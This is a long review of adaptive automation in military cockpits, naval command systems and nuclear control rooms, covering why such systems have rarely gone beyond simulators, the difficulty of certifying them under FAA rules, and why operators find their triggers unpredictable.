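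The Army planned to fit the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate from 2007 but seems not to have done so. Aviation Week reported that the Army was asking companies for ideas on a "cognitive decision aiding system" to help Apache crews manage their workload, 15 years after it had flight-tested the Associate. It would have had little reason to ask if it had already fitted the earlier system.

Apache crews eventually received a system with that name. *US/International Pilots and Maintainers learn newest version of AH-64 Apache Aircraft* (Bazinet, 2021), written for the Army's Apache programme office, reports that units began receiving Version 6 of the AH-64E in January 2021 and that it carried the "first" Cognitive Decision Aiding System. That was more than 22 years after the prototype's first flight. The system is now a normal feature of the aircraft. Military Aerospace's *Army orders AH-64E attack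 helicopters, digital communications, and data networking*, on a $4.7 billion order for new Apaches, quotes Boeing officials listing cognitive decision aiding among the helicopter's selling points.

An associate's name, and perhaps some of its design, is therefore in service, but it is much less clear that an adaptive system is. DOT&E's *AH-64E Apache*, part of the Pentagon test office's report for the 2019 fiscal year, says the new software is meant to improve the pilots' situational awareness. TWZ's *Here's The Army's Plan For Making Its Apaches More Capable At Sea*, from 2018, adds that it is supposed to reduce the crew's workload. TWZ noted that details were limited and guessed that the software would automate parts of targeting, reject false sensor tracks and perhaps suggest lines of attack. Software that always does these things is static automation. It would be adaptive only if it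 did more or less of them as the crew's situation changed, and none of these accounts describes it doing that.

### Systems that measure the operator

The associates relied on knowledge of the mission. Researchers in DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme, which Miller and Dorneich regard as the associates' successor, instead used brain signals and other physiological measurements to detect when a person was overloaded, tired or bored, and then adjusted the flow of information. Of the large military programmes, this programme was the closest to the laboratory experiments with brain signals. Dorneich had worked on Honeywell's part of it from the beginning.

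Miller and Dorneich found that the two traditions had different strengths. The associate programmes had worked hard to define what the machine should do and what it needed permission for, and could let it act on communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons. Augmented Cognition had concentrated on measuring the operator and changed almost nothing except displays. Its researchers rarely asked what kind of control the operator should have over the changes, and Miller and Dorneich thought this might have made them more willing to take risks. The associate teams, by contrast, had to deal with wary pilots from the start.

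They also pointed out that relying on physiological measurements alone is flawed, because the machine's help changes what the sensors measure. If the machine takes over part of a heavy job, the operator's brain signals calm down, and a system that uses only those signals may hand the work back while the whole job is still too heavy for anyone to manage. A system that also tracks the tasks in progress can avoid this mistake. Miller and Dorneich therefore recommended combining the sensors with the task models of the associate programmes. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit had already moved in that direction. It used physiological measurements as a core part of its design, let pilots set in flight what the machine was allowed to do, and led to a cockpit that the company QinetiQ built for Augmented Cognition.

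In 2006 they were still urging the programme's researchers to combine their sensors and display techniques into complete systems for particular users. They named no product in service. The most widely deployed associate they could think of was Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered help to people using Word. Microsoft had developed it with little or no contact with the military research, but it had a similar aim and used some similar methods, inferring what users were trying to do from their behaviour.

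Workloads are also uneven in naval command centres. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by De Greef and Arciszewski, describes a Dutch system for the people who watch the sea and air around a warship. Each aircraft or vessel the sensors detect appears as a "track", and the crew must work out what it is, whether it is friendly, whether it threatens the ship and what to do about it.

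In the Dutch design, the machine and the operator both assess every track continuously, and the system stores their conclusions separately, which makes it easy to shift work between them. At the lowest level of automation, the machine shows its assessment if the operator asks for it. At the second, it points out where the two assessments disagree. At the third, it acts on its own assessment but tells the operator, who can intervene. At the highest, it handles the track alone. Moving some tracks to a higher level relieves a busy operator.

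De Greef and Arciszewski used two kinds of trigger. One is a safety net for a single track, such as a missile that the crew has not engaged by the time it reaches a certain distance. The other responds to general overload. It counts the disagreements between the operator's picture and the system's, on the reasoning that an operator who is falling behind will have more outdated conclusions. It also measures how long the operator takes to react to these disagreements. Reaction times alone had proved a poor trigger because there were too few events and the times varied too much, so the system also uses the number of tracks and how many are hostile, suspect or unidentified, since these need the most thought.

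Two experiments tested parts of this. In the first, 18 students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. As expected, the students' ratings of their own workload rose at each step, which supports using track counts as a rough measure of load. The second experiment is more informative because its participants were four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years at sea. They spent two days on a workstation with four touch screens connected to a simulated combat system, and worked through 20-minute scenarios of conventional warfare and of anti-smuggling patrols under the threat of a terrorist attack. Performance was clearly better when the system adapted than when it did not. Ratings of workload and trust were the same in both conditions.

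O'Hara and Higgins wanted trials like this one, with professional operators doing something close to their own jobs. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the result fits the better laboratory findings. The workstation was a test bed for designing future ones, and de Greef and Arciszewski describe an operational version as an opportunity.

### Control rooms

Designers of nuclear control rooms have been more cautious, mostly letting the operator choose how much the machine does. O'Hara and Higgins gathered the main examples for their 2020 review, partly by visiting a company designing a new reactor.

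The control system of General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor is the best defined of them. It manages normal operation at one of three levels, which the operator selects. At the manual level, the operators decide on and carry out every action without its help. At the semi-automated level, the system monitors the plant and the operators' actions and advises on the next step, but takes no control actions. At the automatic level, it carries out the control actions. It can never operate a safety system, and if a safety system needs changing, it prompts the operator to do so by hand.

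This adaptable system changes the allocation by itself only when it detects an abnormal condition or a major event, such as a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) or a turbine shutdown. It then switches to manual. This fits the literal definition of adaptive automation, but it returns control to the operators just as the plant becomes demanding, which is when adaptive automation was meant to help. An autopilot that disconnects when its sensors fail does much the same. Designers have a sound reason for the switch, since a controller built for normal operation may do the wrong thing in an abnormal one, and separate systems protect the reactor. But the switch exists because of the machine's limits and does not depend on the operator's state.

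Électricité de France, the French power company, tried a more flexible approach in a prototype called FITNESS, intended for its next generation of plants. Its designers believed that any fixed level of automation would sometimes be wrong, because the demands on operators vary. Operators could decide during a procedure which steps to carry out themselves and which to leave to the machine. The layered screens showed the goals of the operation and the state of the main systems at the top and individual components at the bottom, so that operators who had delegated the details could still follow the operation as a whole. FITNESS ran only on a plant simulator, and O'Hara and Higgins found no published test of whether it helped operators.

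NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, had a stronger reason to automate. It wanted to run up to 12 reactors from a single control room, and the US regulator accepted its proposal to do so with a minimum of six licensed operators. O'Hara and Higgins visited the company in 2016, when the design was unfinished, so they describe plans. NuScale intended to automate most tasks but have the operators approve each important step. The automation would start up a reactor in stages, and the operators would check the result of each stage before starting the next. If the concentration of boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, needed adjusting, the system would recommend a change that the operators could accept, alter or reject. The operators would also periodically do some normally automated tasks by hand to keep their skills, much as Bainbridge had suggested in 1983.

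O'Hara and Higgins conclude that all the nuclear systems they examined are operator commanded, but their description of NuScale's plans contains two exceptions. After a reactor trip, the alarm system would automatically switch modes and silence the tripped unit's alarms so that the crew could concentrate on the more important ones. When something disturbed the plant, the large overview display would automatically change to show the information relevant to that disturbance. Both changes are adaptive in the strict sense, since nobody would have to ask for them, but they are modest, since the machine sorts and silences information while people keep control of the reactor. They resemble the simplified radar screen in the Toulouse experiment, except that an event in the plant triggers them, so no sensor is needed to judge how busy the operators are.

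O'Hara and Higgins thought that designers were interested in other triggers, such as the operator's workload, but that systems were unlikely to use them in the near future.

Honeywell took associate technology into oil refining. In 1996 Cochran, Miller and Bullemer presented AEGIS, a system unrelated to the naval one of the same name, for helping refinery and chemical plant operators through abnormal situations. The title of their paper asked whether a Pilot's Associate could "crack crude". Miller and Dorneich call the result "associate-like" and write that lessons from the military programmes, and in some cases actual code, went into assisting automation for refineries, home care of elderly people and several other uses. They do not name a refinery that used the system or explain whether it reallocated tasks or only gave advice. As with the F-22, this is a claim of influence, and it comes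 from people who had helped to build the systems.

### Medicine

Medical machines can adapt without being adaptive automation in the sense used here. A ventilator that provides less support as a patient begins to breathe unaided changes its share of the work in response to the patient, not to how tired or busy the nurse is. This makes it closer to adaptive control. The medical equivalent of an adaptive cockpit would take over one of the clinician's tasks because the clinician was overloaded, or give one back because the clinician was losing track of the situation.

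It is unclear how far anyone has got with such systems. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) offers a little evidence from 14 empirical studies from the previous ten years. Six dealt with cars, five with aerospace and one with shipping, while two specified no sector. None is labelled as medical. But the review searched for research on automation and remote operation, and kept only papers that used the term "adaptive automation". A hospital team might well describe a similar system as decision support or surgical assistance, and this search would have missed it.

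### Are these systems really rare?

O'Hara and Higgins ended their review by noting that few adaptive systems had been used in real operations, which limited what anyone could learn from experience, and they called for more demonstrations. Four years later Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, gave nearly the opposite impression of industries outside manufacturing. They found few practical applications in manufacturing, their subject, but wrote that adaptive automation was "established as a successful logic" in other industries, and gave aeronautics, aviation and cars as examples.

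The distinction between adaptive and adaptable systems cannot by itself explain the disagreement. Bernabei and Costantino count adaptable systems as adaptive automation, but so do O'Hara and Higgins, who still found few systems.

A smaller difference in their definitions probably explains more of it. Operators of nuclear plants have long been able to switch a function between manual and automatic. O'Hara and Higgins do not count this as adaptive automation, because the decision usually has nothing to do with how busy or tired the operator is. Bernabei and Costantino, who have no such rule, call automation dynamic if its level can change during operation, and adaptable if a person has the authority to change it. An autopilot that the pilot engages after take-off and disengages before landing arguably fits that description, in which case adaptive automation would already be in service on every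 airliner. Under the definitions used here, that autopilot is static automation.

But O'Hara and Higgins do not apply their rule consistently. They include General Electric's reactor system, although an operator may pick one of its three levels for reasons unrelated to workload. Without this system, the nuclear industry would have even fewer examples.

Applying the narrow definition, which leaves out adaptable systems, produces a clearer pattern.

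| System | Does it change the allocation itself? | Furthest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Yes, from the pilot's inferred intent | Simulated missions by 1991 |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | Yes by design, though the 1998 simulation left this out | Flight tests, 1998 to 1999 |
| Apache Version 6 decision aid | Not publicly known | In service since 2021 |
| Dutch naval workstation | Yes, from the operator's performance and the number and type of tracks | Simulator trial with naval personnel |
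| General Electric reactor control | Only to return to manual | Part of a commercial reactor design |
| FITNESS | No, the operator chooses | Simulator prototype |
| NuScale control room | Only for alarms and displays | Plans in 2016 |

The systems designed to shift work according to the operator's needs got no further than simulators or test flights. Those that got closer to routine use leave the choice to the operator, change only displays and alarms, or work in ways that are not publicly known. The table covers only a handful of well-documented projects, and military users may have fielded systems without describing them, but it is consistent with O'Hara and Higgins.

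The evidence for the other view is weak. Bernabei and Costantino cite two publications for their statement. One is a 2010 paper by de Greef, Arciszewski and a colleague, whose title describes an evaluation in a "realistic" command-and-control environment. It is part of the Dutch naval research, which does not concern aircraft or cars and, on the evidence above, had got as far as a simulator. The other is the 2013 history of research on people and automation by Hancock and colleagues. Neither is an obvious place to find a record of products in use. The rest of their review does not supply one either, because its 181 documents came mainly from a database of academic literature. Near the end they call adaptive automation more mature in aviation and cars than in manufacturing, but they also write that many experiments are still simulations that need further validation.

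They may have meant that the research was mature. Of the 14 studies that Saghafian and colleagues analysed, 11 concerned cars or aerospace. Someone who surveys the literature will find far more research on these two industries than on others, and may mistake the amount of research for the amount of use.

In one sense, Bernabei and Costantino could be right even under the narrow definition. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision takes over a task from the driver in response to an event, without being asked, and functions of this kind are in everyday use. They do not need to estimate the driver's workload or intentions. The designers of the Pilot's Associate and the Dutch workstation attempted the harder task of working out how a particular person was coping and dividing the work accordingly. Among the systems described here, only the Apache's decision aid might have carried that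 idea into service, and public information about it does not show that it did.

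## Why is adaptive automation hard to certify?

Airlines may use only aircraft and cockpit equipment that an aviation authority has approved. Systems that respond to an operator's state or intentions have not gone beyond simulators and test flights, perhaps because their developers could not have convinced an authority that they were safe. Civil aviation is a good field for examining this explanation because its authorities publish detailed accounts of the evidence they expect. To get approval in the United States, a company must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its equipment does its job, that it fails rarely enough given the harm a failure could cause, and that the crew can predict its behaviour.

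### What a manufacturer must show

Showing that ordinary equipment does its job is fairly simple. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to comply with the main rule on equipment failures, lets manufacturers use tests, analysis or experience with similar equipment on other aircraft. An adaptive system is harder to assess this way. If it is meant to help an overloaded pilot, the manufacturer must first establish what counts as overload.

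The permitted rate of failure depends on how bad the effects would be, including the effects on the crew.

| Class of failure | Effect on the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely | about 1 in 10 million |
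| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and assumed that system failures caused a tenth of them. It later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

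10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

These classes include workload, which creates a dilemma for adaptive automation. Suppose a system takes over navigation when the pilot is overloaded. If the manufacturer relies on it to keep the workload acceptable, a failure to take over could leave the crew unable to do their tasks properly. That failure would be classed as hazardous and allowed only about once in ten million flight hours. The manufacturer can avoid that limit by showing that the crew can manage without the system, but this also shows that the aircraft does not need it. Either way, the system adds a new danger, because it might hand navigation back at a bad moment.

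Since 2013 a separate US rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, has covered equipment that pilots use from their seats. Manufacturers must show that trained crews can safely do all the tasks associated with the equipment, both on its own and in combination with other cockpit equipment. Any behaviour that matters to those tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene. The European Union's authority, EASA, uses the same words in CS 25.1302.

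The FAA explained what this means in its 2013 guidance on the rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. A trained crew should know what a system is doing and why, but need not know all its internal logic. Displays should show the system's present state, its goal and what it will do next. If the system changes mode without a command, the crew must have enough indication to notice.

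An adaptive system could meet most of these expectations, but a trigger based on operator state makes it hard to show pilots when the next change will come. Pilots can see the altitude at which an autopilot will level off, but they cannot feel their own EEG index approaching a threshold, and a gauge that showed it would be one more thing to watch. If equipment automatically removes data from a display to help the crew in an emergency, the manufacturer must also show that the crew still have the information they need. A cockpit version of the simplified radar screen from the Toulouse experiment would have to meet this requirement. The FAA does not accept analysis alone for new ways of managing displays and recommends simulation or flight tests of typical situations.

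The clause on predictability does not apply to equipment that runs with little or no human involvement, such as a computer that controls an engine. A machine that always does a job by itself is therefore easier to certify on this point than one that does it only sometimes. The FAA also expects more rigorous evidence for designs that are new, complex or closely connected to other systems. It judges novelty partly by whether a design changes the crew's tasks or responsibilities, which adaptive automation does by definition.

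The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) sets out the agency's approach to highly automated aircraft more generally. It classifies the automation of each task by what the pilot still has to do. *Assistive* automation helps a pilot who does the task. *Supervised* automation does the task while the pilot watches. *Alternative* automation does the task unwatched in some conditions, and the pilot does it in the others. *Autonomous* automation does the task unwatched in all conditions, and the pilot has no means of doing it. The category helps determine how reliable the automation must be.

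As McDaniel argued about fighter cockpits, an overloaded pilot has no attention to spare for supervising automation. Automation that relieves such a pilot of a task must therefore be alternative, and reliable enough to run unwatched. But if it is that reliable, the manufacturer could leave it on. The remaining reason to give the task back is to keep the pilot skilled and attentive, and the laboratory evidence for that benefit is thin.

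The framework indicates what the FAA prefers, though it sets no new requirements. It recommends reducing the variety of modes, settings and combinations that a pilot must manage, and it repeats that behaviour should be "predictable and unambiguous" from the pilot's point of view. To achieve this, it suggests, among other things, merging automated tasks into a few large ones and making control automation autonomous. Both suggestions would steer designers away from automation that passes tasks back and forth with the pilot.

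### Counting the configurations

A simple count shows why the FAA wants fewer combinations. Suppose that each of six cockpit tasks can be either manual or automatic. There are then 2⁶, or 64, configurations. The system could switch from each of them to any of the other 63, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible switches. For *n* tasks the number is

2ⁿ × (2ⁿ − 1),

so a seventh task would raise it to 16,256. A design limited to two configurations has only two switches, one that starts the help and one that ends it.

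The number grows even faster if tasks have more than two arrangements. Six tasks with three arrangements each, as the contact report had in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, would give 729 configurations and 530,712 switches between them.

No rule requires a separate test of every switch. If the system moves only one task at a time, six tasks produce 384 switches instead of 4,032, and a manufacturer can group similar ones. A conventional cockpit in which pilots can turn six functions on and off independently also has 64 configurations, and authorities approve such cockpits. In those cockpits, the pilots make the changes themselves, so they know when each one happens and usually why. An adaptive system can make a change that the pilots neither chose nor expected, and the FAA's guidance links unexpected mode changes to incidents and accidents.

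The number of configurations is therefore an obstacle to certifying ambitious designs, but not adaptive automation with only two or three, such as the Toulouse system, which had two.

### Adaptive control is a different problem

Discussions of certification often treat adaptive automation and adaptive control together. In the NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) explains why commercial aircraft did not use adaptive control after about five decades of research. The FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace because nobody had settled how to verify the software.

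Jacklin discusses controllers that learn while the aircraft is flying. After damage to a wing, for example, such a controller would estimate how the aircraft now responds and adjust its own settings to keep it flyable. But a malfunction could make a healthy aircraft unflyable. Learning is also hard to guarantee. A controller learns from its errors, so when it is controlling well it has little to learn from and may start to fit its settings to sensor noise. Engineers can add a small disturbance to keep it learning, but this makes the control worse.

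The main standard for developing and checking aviation software at the time was DO-178B. Jacklin divided its guidelines into 25 topics and judged that six were harder to satisfy for adaptive controllers, including defining the requirements, planning the verification and writing the test cases. Some developers replied that existing methods could satisfy all of them. Jacklin accepted that developers could produce the documents, but the standard had no measure of whether the documents were good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers had to decide that, and they had no earlier approval to compare with.

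Manufacturers already use a limited form of adaptive control called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate controller settings for many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer selects the right settings as conditions change. The controller is fixed within each combination, so engineers can test it in the usual way before flight.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA, found that adaptive systems had worked in industrial plants and missile guidance but still not in civil aviation. It pointed out that safety assurance depends on being able to specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone uses it. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) reached the same conclusion for NASA in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, and regarded this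 requirement as a serious barrier to software with adaptive control or artificial intelligence.

Adaptive automation need not face the same barrier, even though Wilkinson and colleagues define adaptive systems broadly enough to include displays that respond to the user's state. A rule that switches tasks can be ordinary software that always does the same thing given the same input. For example, "If the workload index is above 0.7, hide aircraft outside the sector" is easy to specify, and engineers can test it completely on the ground. Neither the rule nor the threshold changes in flight.

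Triggers that software learns from data are harder to certify. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that NASA researchers thought necessary for certifying neural networks in aircraft. The researchers considered only networks that finish learning before they enter service, and did not say how much evidence would be enough. The workload index in Toulouse also stopped learning before the main test, but the software had learned different weights for each student. If a manufacturer used the same method in an airliner, the authority would have to approve the procedure for fitting the index to any pilot who might fly the aircraft, and would never see most of the fitted indexes.

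### The part that depends on a person

Verification checks that software does what its designers specified, while validation checks that it meets the real need. Verification can establish that a computer calculates the workload index correctly, but validation would have to establish that an index above the threshold means this pilot needs help, and no authority has an accepted test for that. Nor is there an agreed measurement for a requirement to "help when the pilot is overloaded". The students' own ratings in Toulouse might have provided one, but they did not show a significant benefit.

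Demonstrating a rate of one failure in ten million flight hours by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead combine parts that fail independently. If each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. A second set of electrodes would protect against a broken wire in the same way. It would not help if a pilot's brain signals didn't mean what the designers assumed, because both sets would work as designed and give the same misleading reading.

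The other gap concerns what the pilot does after the change. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that the crew will act to limit the effects of a failure, provided they consider what information the crew have, how complicated the action is and how long the response takes. These assumptions must also agree with relevant service experience. The 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, as required by a law Congress passed in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In an adaptive cockpit, the crew must respond every time a task changes hands, in normal flight as well as after failures, and there is almost no service experience to draw on. As with adaptive control, applicants have no earlier approval to compare with.

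The FAA acknowledged part of this gap in its 2025 framework, which lists as one difficulty of new automation that traditional methods of assessing failures ignore the range of pilot behaviour and performance. Authorities can study pilots by watching qualified crews in a simulator. This works fairly well for a fixed cockpit, because all the crews have the same tasks. In an adaptive cockpit, two crews flying the same scenario may receive different tasks at different times, so a small sample of crews shows less about what the next crew will experience.

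### What the guidance leaves out

A manufacturer could cope with uncertain evidence more easily if official guidance gave some numbers to work to. For their 2020 nuclear review, O'Hara and Higgins looked through the human factors guidelines of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense. The fullest are short. The nuclear regulator has five guidelines for adaptive automation and the FAA has nine, which date from 2003. The guidelines do not explain:

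- how to set an invoking threshold;
- how many configurations operators can manage before the system becomes too complicated; or
- how long a configuration should last before the system may change it again.

Designers have had to choose these values themselves, as the experimenters did in Toulouse and in Cabrall and colleagues' driving study. Their choices may be sensible, but a certification engineer would have no standard to compare them with.

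Some of the existing guidelines are also hard to put into practice. The FAA recommends starting automated help when the user ignores a "critical amount" of information, but does not define that amount. It also advises against starting the help unexpectedly or when the user may not want it. The nuclear regulator recommends warning operators of a change they did not request, early enough for them to override it, but such a warning gives overloaded operators another decision to make.

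Researchers disagree about who should control changes in automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended in 2007 that early adaptive systems leave the decision to the operator, either by asking permission or by giving a chance to refuse, except where safety requires an immediate response. Steinhauser and colleagues recommended in 2009 that the system control the change and that people be able to intervene when it fails to recognise new conditions. O'Hara and Higgins doubted that this was achievable yet. Physiological readings can change rapidly, movement disturbs them, and nobody had shown that they would work in a real control room.

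Guidance on whether to choose adaptive automation at all is equally sparse. O'Hara and Higgins found that recent methods for dividing work between people and machines mention changing the division during operation as an option but do not explain when to prefer it. This leaves designers with little help in justifying the choice to a regulator, which they would not have to do for static automation.

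The FAA's 2025 framework recommends fewer modes but does not specify how many are acceptable, and it gives no guidance on thresholds or minimum times.

### Proposed solutions

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposed using safety cases to certify systems that change their behaviour while running. A safety case sets out the claims about a system's safety, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. Standards such as DO-178B, by contrast, specify only the evidence that a manufacturer must produce. Rushby thought this works in conservative fields, where standards can absorb the lessons of earlier systems, but is likely to work less well where innovation is faster.

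Rushby recognised that a long argument can look convincing and still contain a mistake, and proposed checking such arguments with automatic tools. He also suggested deriving a simple monitor from the safety case to decide when the system may enter its adaptive mode. The monitor might be simple enough for an assessor to estimate the probability that it contains no faults.

O'Hara and Higgins describe an attempt by Cahill and Callari in 2015 to apply safety cases to adaptive automation in aircraft. The method starts by validating the requirements, then tests simple prototypes, and ends with realistic scenarios in an advanced simulator. It must show that pilots know which tasks the machine has taken over and can avoid being surprised by it. O'Hara and Higgins thought the method promising, but it is general and has seen little use. A manufacturer can use a safety case to present evidence about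 the trigger and the pilot's response, but must still gather that evidence, and the safety case may only make it more obvious that the evidence is missing.

Another solution is to limit how far the system may adapt, as gain scheduling does. A manufacturer could define two or three configurations in advance, test each as if it were a fixed design, and allow the system to switch only between them. The nuclear regulator's guidelines already recommend predefined roles for people and machines, partly because a limited number of options is easier to understand. Limiting the configurations would solve the problem of counting them and much of the software problem. But a gain-scheduled controller selects its settings from speed and altitude, which instruments measure directly. Adaptive automation would be comparable only if its trigger were also something instruments can measure, such as the phase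 of flight or the approach of another aircraft. Such an event trigger is much easier to certify, but as Parasuraman and colleagues noted in 1992, it cannot detect whether the pilot is struggling.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026) take a more mathematical approach in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, setting limits on what automation may do to a pilot's workload. They start from a weakness in systems that adjust their help to the operator's state. Faulty help changes how the aircraft moves and how hard the pilot works, and the system then uses readings of both to decide how much more help to allow. Miller and Dorneich had pointed out a related weakness in systems that rely on brain signals alone.

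Uzun and Yildiz's solution is to run a simulated pilot who receives no help alongside the real flight. They define workload as

w = y² + ẏ²,

where *y* is the pilot's control command and ẏ is how fast it is changing. The software calculates an upper and a lower limit for *w* from the unaided simulation, so faulty help cannot shift the limits. A third limit keeps the aircraft and the pilot close to the state that they would be in without help. At each moment, the software finds the assistance closest to what the automation requests that satisfies all three limits. Switching the assistance off always satisfies them, so the software always has a permitted choice.

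They tested this in a simulation of an F-16 following a changing pitch angle. Normal assistance reduced the tracking error by 30% compared with the pilot alone. With the limits on, it reduced the error by only 13%, less than half the benefit. They then introduced four faults, such as help that pushed the wrong way and help 35 times too strong. Without the limits, the faults raised the error by 8% to 77%. With the limits, the error stayed within 14% of the unaided pilot's.

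This is a stronger guarantee than most adaptive systems can offer, but it does not apply to the situation designers want adaptive automation for. The limits keep the workload close to its unaided level, so a pilot who is overloaded without help would stay overloaded. The method also assumes that turning the automation off is safe, which is doubtful when the pilot cannot cope alone. It covers a single shared control task and no transfer of tasks. Both the proof and the tests use an equation in place of a pilot, so they do not provide the evidence about real pilots that certification lacks.

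### The armed forces as a test

The armed forces approve their own aircraft, so they could have put adaptive cockpits into service without the FAA's consent. Jacklin noted that a military operator flying in restricted airspace might tolerate some failures that would be unacceptable among civil traffic. The armed forces were also willing to use adaptive software, as Wilkinson and colleagues' example of missile guidance shows. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the Department of Defense's standard on designing for human users requires automated systems to provide a way to change how tasks are divided between the user and the automation, but gives no further guidance on how to do this.

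Civil certification does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since adaptive cockpits are uncommon in military aircraft too. The clearest military candidate is the Apache's decision aid, and even that may not be adaptive. The FAA's rule on predictable behaviour also came more than 20 years after the first Pilot's Associate simulations, and none of the cockpit systems described so far reached the stage at which a civil authority would have had to accept or refuse it.

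The test does not completely rule out certification as a cause. Military services run their own airworthiness reviews and operational tests, and an Army test pilot has as much reason as an FAA engineer to ask how the system detects that the crew is overloaded. The lack of evidence about triggers and pilots' responses is a problem for any buyer, whatever the law requires. It probably helps explain why the armed forces accepted adaptive software more readily in missiles, which have no crew, than in cockpits.

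Most of the difficulties that Miller and Dorneich reported from the military programmes, such as poor integration and lack of money, were not about certification. The pilots who would have to fly with an associate demanded a way to override it, and they would have wanted one even if every authority had approved the system.

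## Why do operators find adaptive automation unpredictable?

The pilots who refused to fly with a software associate they could not override mistrusted it even though it followed fixed rules. Most adaptive systems are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Dorneich, Rogers and colleagues found in *Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck* (2016) that pilots can still perceive these systems as non-deterministic. This happens because the people affected by an adaptation often cannot see what triggered it.

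### Rules that pilots cannot see

What a deterministic system does can be written as

action = f(s, h),

where *s* is everything the pilot can see, such as the altitude, the weather and the tasks waiting, and *h* is what only the computer has, such as a workload index or an estimate of the pilot's intentions. Suppose that a system takes over the radio when the index passes 0.70. A pilot flies two approaches to the same runway in the same weather, and the index reaches 0.71 on the first and 0.69 on the second. The system takes the radio the first time but not the second. Nothing the pilot could see was different, so the pilot has little chance of learning the rule from experience.

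Dorneich and colleagues analysed which kinds of trigger and change were likely to cause trouble, then drew up eight storyboards of adaptive cockpit systems for pilots to evaluate. When the rules were simple and obvious, the pilots did not seem to distinguish adaptive automation from ordinary automation. They saw more risk when the triggers were so complicated and opaque that the system's behaviour looked non-deterministic. The risks and benefits of the change depended on the level of the task and on whether the system altered control or only information.

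Storyboards are a weak test because nobody flew with these systems, and pilots may judge a system differently when they have to land with it. The pilots who tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in a simulator had more experience to judge from, and they found it almost always predictable despite its false alarms. On a five-point frequency scale, they rated how often it recognised an unexpected enemy contact at 4.15, slightly above "frequently", and how often it gave false alarms at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then".

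Miller and Hannen suggested that this predictability, together with the lit buttons that showed the software's estimate of everyone's tasks, might explain why the pilots tolerated its mistakes. The buttons made part of *h* visible and let the pilots correct it. The pilots rated them between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, although some complained of too little training with them. It also helped that Army crews train exhaustively in set procedures, so an estimate of the current task usually matches something they recognise. But the simulated system only rearranged displays, and pilots can tolerate a wrong page more easily than losing a task.

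### When the trigger is wrong

After the trial, Miller and Hannen listed improvements that included better handling of deliberate attacks, which the software could confuse with an unexpected contact. Both probably involve weapons swinging round and certain radio calls, which the software monitors. A trigger can also fail to fire, leaving the operator without help and possibly unaware that any was due.

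Operators resent some interventions more than others. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2012 analysis by Inagaki and Sheridan, who thought operators could accept a machine that makes a needed response when they can't or don't, but might resist one that stops them from doing what they want, even when their response is inappropriate. A false trigger takes work away from someone who is coping, so it is likely to feel like interference. Johnson gives the example of an operator who could have recovered from a small error but loses the task as soon as the system detects it. In some of the experiments Johnson reviewed, this kind of adaptation seemed to add stress, perhaps because people worried that the machine would take over whenever they faltered.

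How often a trigger is wrong depends on how rare overload is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose that a pilot is overloaded in 2% of one-minute periods, and that a detector classifies 90% of minutes correctly whether or not the pilot is overloaded. In 600 minutes, or ten hours of flying, there are 12 minutes of overload and 588 without it. The detector correctly triggers help in 0.9 × 12, or about 11, of the overloaded minutes. It also triggers help in 0.1 × 588, or about 59, of the others. Only about 16% of its triggers are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of minutes with overload and *r* is the detector's accuracy,

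share of triggers that are correct = rp / [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)].

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, again over 600 minutes.

| Assumptions | Correct triggers | False triggers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy, overload in 2% of minutes | 11 | 59 | 16% |
| 75% accuracy, overload in 2% of minutes | 9 | 147 | 6% |
| 99% accuracy, overload in 2% of minutes | 12 | 6 | 67% |
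| Two independent 90% detectors that must agree, overload in 2% of minutes | 10 | 6 | 62% |
| 90% accuracy, overload in a third of minutes | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The last row resembles an experiment. In Toulouse, five of the fifteen minutes in each scenario were hard traffic, and a detector that works well on that mixture could be a nuisance on a quiet flight. A false trigger makes the automation take over tasks when the pilot is not overloaded. On a quiet flight the pilot may already have too little to do, so losing more work pushes them towards the out-of-the-loop condition that adaptive automation was meant to prevent.

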